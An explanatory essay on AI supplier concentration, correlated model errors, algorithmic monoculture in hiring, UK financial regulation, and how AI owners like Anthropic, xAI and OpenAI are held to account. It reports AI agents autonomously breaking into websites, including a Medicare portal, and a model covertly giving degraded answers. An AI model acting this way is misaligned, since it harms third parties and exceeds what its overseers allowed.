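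Shared errors also make it riskier to use one AI model to check another. Suppose each of two models gets 10 percent of questions wrong, and each question has three possible wrong answers. If their errors are independent, they will give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 percent of questions. But if they struggle with the same questions, they might both be wrong on 5 percent of all questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, the second model will miss the first model's errors on 3 percent of all questions. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

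### How several suppliers can amount to one

Different models may also rely on the same data or computers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that decision-making systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. Developers all train their language models on much of the same public web.

Even a small shared dependency can greatly increase the risk that many services fail together. Suppose the ten services use ten different models, but all the models run in one cloud, which causes a tenth of each service's failures. The chance that all ten services fail on the same day is then about 0.1 percent. That is a tenth of the risk with a single shared model, but far higher than the risk with ten independent services.

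Buyers may also not know that the services they use depend on the same model. A bank might buy customer-service software from one company and document-checking software from another, and later discover that both send their requests to GPT.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76 percent of surveyed financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's. Many firms therefore use more than one supplier, but they don't necessarily have a backup. A bank that uses GPT for customer service and Gemini for fraud checks is exposed to failures at both companies. It has a backup only if it has tested each model on the other's job and can switch quickly.

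### When every employer uses the same model

Dependence on one model can be especially harmful to the people it misjudges. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply for the same ten jobs, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If the errors are independent, almost everyone gets several interviews, and the chance that any given applicant gets none is about one in ten million. If all ten employers use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, 800 people get ten interviews each and 200 get none. The average is eight interviews per person in both cases, but with the shared model, all the rejections go to the same 200 people.

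Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can also hurt the employers. In their basic model, two firms take turns hiring from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. Each firm therefore does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it and it ranks a weak candidate second, the firm that picks second will hire that person, even though its own recruiter might have noticed someone better. Under some conditions, the two firms together hire better people if both use their own recruiters.

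Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms had used the same model in the same way, the figure would have been 75 percent. These results suggest that 20 models give applicants much less of a second chance than 20 independent recruiters would. The percentages don't measure error, though, because some applicants aren't suited to the job and a good recruiter would reject them too.

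The effect on hiring as a whole may be small. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help applicants on average, because roughly the same number get jobs and those with several offers have more choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That is a good reason not to expect the quality of hiring to collapse, but it doesn't help the 200 people without interviews.

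### When a central repair is worth the shared risk

Supporters of large platforms reply that a central supplier can repair every copy of a model at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that an update was making the model behave badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and users didn't have to install anything.

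If every supplier had one serious fault a year and each fault lasted five days, one supplier with a billion users would expose people to 5 billion user-days of faulty service a year. Ten suppliers with 100 million users each would produce the same total. If the large supplier could find and repair its fault in two days, its total would fall to 2 billion.

The large supplier is then the better choice if the harm builds up slowly and someone can undo it, as when a writing assistant uses too many clichés for two days. With software that sends payments, most of the damage could happen in the first hour, and a quick repair wouldn't bring back the money. A central repair also helps less if people can't manage without the service in the meantime.

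A repair can also fail to reach the computers that need it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

A central update can cause failures across many services as well as repair them. Members of a group that advises British regulators have complained that AI suppliers change their products at short notice and give customers little control, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. Releasing updates in stages would reduce the risk of widespread failures, but urgent security repairs would still have to go to everyone immediately.

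### How British financial regulators treat AI suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 financial firms about their use of AI. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 percent in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The 2024 survey covered different firms, so the increase is only approximate. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported.

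Only 24 percent of firms reported deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Most firms relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances.

Most firms still keep AI away from the most dangerous tasks. Of the 105 that answered detailed questions, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as making trades or payments. This limits the harm a shared error could currently do.

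The main legal tool is the Critical Third Parties regime, which applies to suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank, its banking supervisor and the FCA oversee the services that matter to the whole financial system. These regulators can demand information, assess how well a supplier would cope with disruption and enforce rules, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The supplier must also communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. Banks remain responsible for their own backup plans.

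In April 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the critical third parties regime by the end of the year, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Treasury designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three suppliers of payment and other financial technology, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

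Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Leaving them out is defensible while banks mostly use their models to help staff, but it will be harder to justify if payments or fraud checks come to depend on those models. Regulators may oversee some of the models indirectly, because cloud companies sell access to them, but regulators who oversee a cloud service don't necessarily learn how OpenAI tests an update.

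The regulators' approach works better for outages than for wrong answers. British financial firms must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that a lending model can become steadily less accurate without going offline, so a limit on downtime alone wouldn't detect the problem. Shelby also proposes limits on errors and regular practice at working without the model. A bank that plans to use human staff when the model fails has to keep those staff employed.

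The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is making financial firms more connected through shared technologies and suppliers. The Bank is testing whether AI could lead many traders to sell at once during a market crisis. It also plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

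A test built around cyberattacks could still miss errors that spread slowly. In its June discussion, the advisory group noted that such errors may become apparent only when someone compares several firms (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Regulators could make that comparison by sending the same thousand invented loan applications to every large bank. If the banks' systems all rejected the same creditworthy applicants, regulators would have found a shared error that no bank could have detected from its own decisions alone.

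## Who can hold the owners of AI platforms to account

If regulators found that every bank's AI was rejecting the same creditworthy applicants, they could order the banks to stop using it. They would have more trouble getting the AI's owner to fix the model, because few outsiders can overrule the company.

### Four decisions that owners make

An owner decides what its model may say, who may use it, when it changes and when access ends. Outsiders have slightly more influence over some of these decisions than others.

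| Owner's decision | Who finds out | Where people can appeal | Who can overrule the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model may say | Everyone, if the owner publishes its instructions; hardly anyone, if the change is in training | Usually only to the owner | Usually nobody, unless an answer breaks the law |
| Who may use it | Applicants learn their own result | Usually only to the owner | Governments, and sometimes competition authorities |
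| When it changes | Developers usually get notice of new versions; app users may not | Usually only to the owner | Rarely anyone |
| When access ends | The customer, sometimes only days before | To the owner, or to a court if the owner broke a contract | Courts, and sometimes competition authorities |

Anthropic gave the coding start-up Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its access to Claude in 2025, according to Windsurf's chief executive. OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and although users could complain, the company made the decision each time. It first removed the model in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice.

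*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. GPT-4o's paying users got recourse, but Windsurf had to find another way to supply its customers.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards. On page 13, the company disclosed that Fable would deliberately give worse help to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. When Fable detected risky questions about hacking or biology, it openly passed them to a weaker model.

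Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which lists three ways Anthropic might weaken an answer: altering the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction), or retraining a small set of parameters. Anthropic said recent models could speed up their own development, and it didn't want to give the same help to companies breaking its ban on using Claude to build competitors.

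*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. That is 300 requests in every million, and many of them could come from people who aren't building rival models. For example, if 100 of the million came from people who were, the filter might catch 90. If it also wrongly flagged 0.02 percent of the other requests, that would add about 200, so more than two-thirds of the weakened answers would go to people who weren't building a rival. They could complain or use another model if Fable openly refused to help, but with a hidden limit, a researcher might spend weeks looking for a mistake in her own work.

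Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic itself could still use the model for frontier research, which would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy made it more believable that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

A day after the release, Anthropic promised to make the limits visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand people probing it for ways around it (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms. The company called its decision to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go openly to the older Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each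 refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes the change in a list of corrections dated 11 June.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable to develop frontier models, but that its serious mistake was hiding the limits. Konwinski objects more fundamentally that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Konwinski's, because Anthropic still decides which AI research Fable will help with.

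Public criticism got Anthropic to reverse the policy very quickly, but only because the company had disclosed it. If it hadn't, researchers would have had trouble proving that Fable's answers were being weakened. The reversal didn't fix the answers Anthropic had already weakened, and the company's explanation didn't include an offer to identify them.

### How xAI changed Grok's politics

Elon Musk's xAI has repeatedly changed how Grok answers political questions, often by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Adding a sentence there can affect the answers all users get, without any retraining.

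In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's system prompts.

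The changes that July were deliberate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it responded that right-wing political violence in America had been deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. xAI then instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised, blamed a code change that had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X, and removed the instruction about political incorrectness.

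The New York Times tested the effect of these updates with 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues.

Those counts are fairly weak evidence of an overall shift. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to the right and 14 to the left would happen by chance about three times in ten. The connection with Musk's complaints is more persuasive. Grok once called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main concerns.

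A model can move towards its owner's views without becoming more extreme than other models. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI, asked Grok 4 and three competitors 2,500 political questions in July 2025. It found that all four leaned left on average and that Grok was closer to the centre than some of the others. Someone who thinks most chatbots are too left-wing could see Musk's changes as a correction. But Musk was deciding what counted as correct for a model that also answers questions inside a large social network he owns.

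Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders see some of these decisions, but not what the model learned in training. When Grok 4 came out, users noticed it searching for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, although the published prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should look for the views of its company or Musk, and changed the prompt to discourage this.

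### What boards can do

A board can overrule a chief executive, but whether it does so depends on who chooses the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent of the OpenAI business after a restructuring in October 2025, and it can appoint and remove all the directors of the business. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves.

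The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no shares or other financial stake in the company, but they have real power over it because they have the right to elect a majority of its board. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. If someone holds a fraction s of all the shares, and only their shares carry ten votes, their share of the votes is

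10s / (10s + 1 − s)

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13.5 percent of Meta's shares, but his shares carry ten votes each, while most others carry one. This gives him about 61 percent of the votes, so other shareholders can't replace him or elect a director he opposes.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public-benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty, so using ChatGPT doesn't give someone the right to sue OpenAI for neglecting its mission.

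### Employees and customers

Employees can overrule a board if enough of them threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and Altman returned within five days. But the staff used their power to restore the chief executive, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

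Employees have had less success with warnings about safety. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI staff told managers months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees knew about the problem long before any regulator did but couldn't stop the tests.

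Customers can leave, but in the search experiment described earlier, people barely reacted when researchers made Bing's results worse. Customers are even less likely to leave over a hidden change.

### Courts and laws

Courts can order a company to pay for harm, but usually only after it has happened. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over chatbots, partly because it isn't clear which laws apply.

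American courts are unlikely to make Grok politically neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court said a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. The Court hasn't decided how far this principle protects an AI model's output.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must give technical information to companies that build on their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission, but the Act doesn't give it a general right to keep using the model.

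A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the maximum EU fine for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion would be $900 million.

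California's definition of a critical incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into a website and copies data. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off its published list of incidents.

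### How much companies disclose

Outsiders can't challenge decisions they don't know about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual study, gives 13 developers a point for each of 100 transparency indicators they satisfy. The indicators include the data and computing power that went into a model and how people use it after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

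Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies, with average scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies have changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. If those four averaged 20, the other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers alone could account for half the fall. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta, which wasn't a newcomer, dropped from 60 to 31, though the stricter criteria may explain some of that.

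Companies can score well on disclosure while making bad decisions. Anthropic told the public about its hidden limits on Fable and still had to withdraw them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, and the companies agreed dates for them in December.

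| Layer | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks those controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

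Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord resembles the system for checking a listed company's accounts, which also has internal controls, internal and outside auditors and a board committee. But after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Under the accord, nobody inspects the auditors. Each company hires its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives them.

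The "morally binding" accord on AI self-policing specifies no penalty for a company that breaks it. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" without saying what they would be, and Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

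AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their voluntary promises to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments that AI developers made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent, and the average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent. The scores rely on public information, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Outsiders could face the same problem under the new accord, because nothing requires a company to publish its auditor's report.

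The companies also influence the government that is supposed to watch them. Technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI in May (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). In June he signed an order that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety pact with Trump on the company's behalf. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). This doesn't prove that donations affected the pact, but it is a good reason not to leave enforcement to the president's discretion.

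The government has also been secretive. In August, the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models, but the White House wouldn't release it publicly, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### The owners' case for setting their own rules

Companies can change their own rules much faster than governments can act. Anthropic reversed its policy on hidden limits in about a day, while the European Commission took almost eight months to act against Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp. A law written in 2024 might have required tests that were useless for the AI agents of 2026. Zuckerberg presented the White House accord as a start.

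Companies can also drop a rule quickly, however, and several developers have weakened their promises to pause dangerous work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning a private standards body that would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents, according to Görgen. The body could write good technical rules, but its members would have an interest in reporting requirements that don't embarrass them.

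The owners' stronger argument is that governments can abuse control of AI. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma the models shouldn't promote. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may also punish a company for refusing certain uses of its model.

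These cases are good reasons to keep officials from deciding which political answers are correct. They are much weaker arguments against requiring xAI to announce changes to Grok's instructions, because that requirement applies equally whether the answers move left or right.

### Which remedy would change which decision

| Remedy | What the model may say | Who may use it | When it changes | When access ends |
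|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reveals new instructions | Reveals the rules for admission | Gives customers time to test | Gives customers time to move |
| Independent appeal | Little effect on a general political slant | Can reverse an unfair refusal | Little effect | Can restore an account |
| Outside audit | Can find hidden limits and slants | Can find unequal treatment | Can check whether the owner tested the change | Can check the stated reason |
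| Structural separation | Little effect | Reduces the motive to exclude rivals | Little effect | Reduces the motive to cut off rivals |

Requiring companies to give notice is the easiest remedy and would affect all four decisions. As a precedent, a 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces to give sellers at least 15 days' notice of new terms and usually 30 days' notice before closing an account. An AI company would need an exception for urgent repairs, which it could announce afterwards. If explaining a safeguard would help attackers defeat it, the company could give the details to an auditor and tell the public only that the safeguard exists. With such notice, users of Fable would have known that Anthropic might weaken their answers, and could have chosen another model for their research.

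Appeals to an independent body would help people who lose access unfairly. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, can overrule it on individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta can ignore its recommendations on policy. EU users of social networks can take some disputes to certified outside bodies, although their decisions aren't binding. AI companies would have to limit which cases people could appeal. If a model received a billion requests a day and flagged 0.03 percent of them, an appeal body could face up to 300,000 cases a day. It could hear appeals from people who had lost their accounts and check a random sample of the other cases for patterns.

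Outside audits could uncover changes that users can't see. An auditor could ask Grok the same 400 political questions before and after each update. If answers were equally likely to move either way, a split of 220 to 180 or wider would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. This would make the test much more informative than one with 41 questions. The auditor could detect a shift without having to decide which answers are right.

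Whether auditors report honestly can depend on who hires them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others check their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund that a public body would use to hire auditors.

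An audit law would also need enough qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that certified assessors and some of the methods they would use don't exist yet. It especially warns against Congress overriding state AI laws before a federal replacement is ready, which would leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

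Structural separation would forbid one company from owning two businesses whose interests conflict, such as a phone operating system and an AI assistant. If Google had to sell Android, the new owner would have less reason to favour Gemini over Claude, though Google could still pay it to do so. Separation would also make it harder to fix the model and the phone's permissions together, and could raise prices because two companies would each add a profit margin. These drawbacks are hard to justify if the problem is that a company changed a model without telling anyone. Making Musk sell X would limit Grok's reach, but he could still rewrite its instructions at any time.
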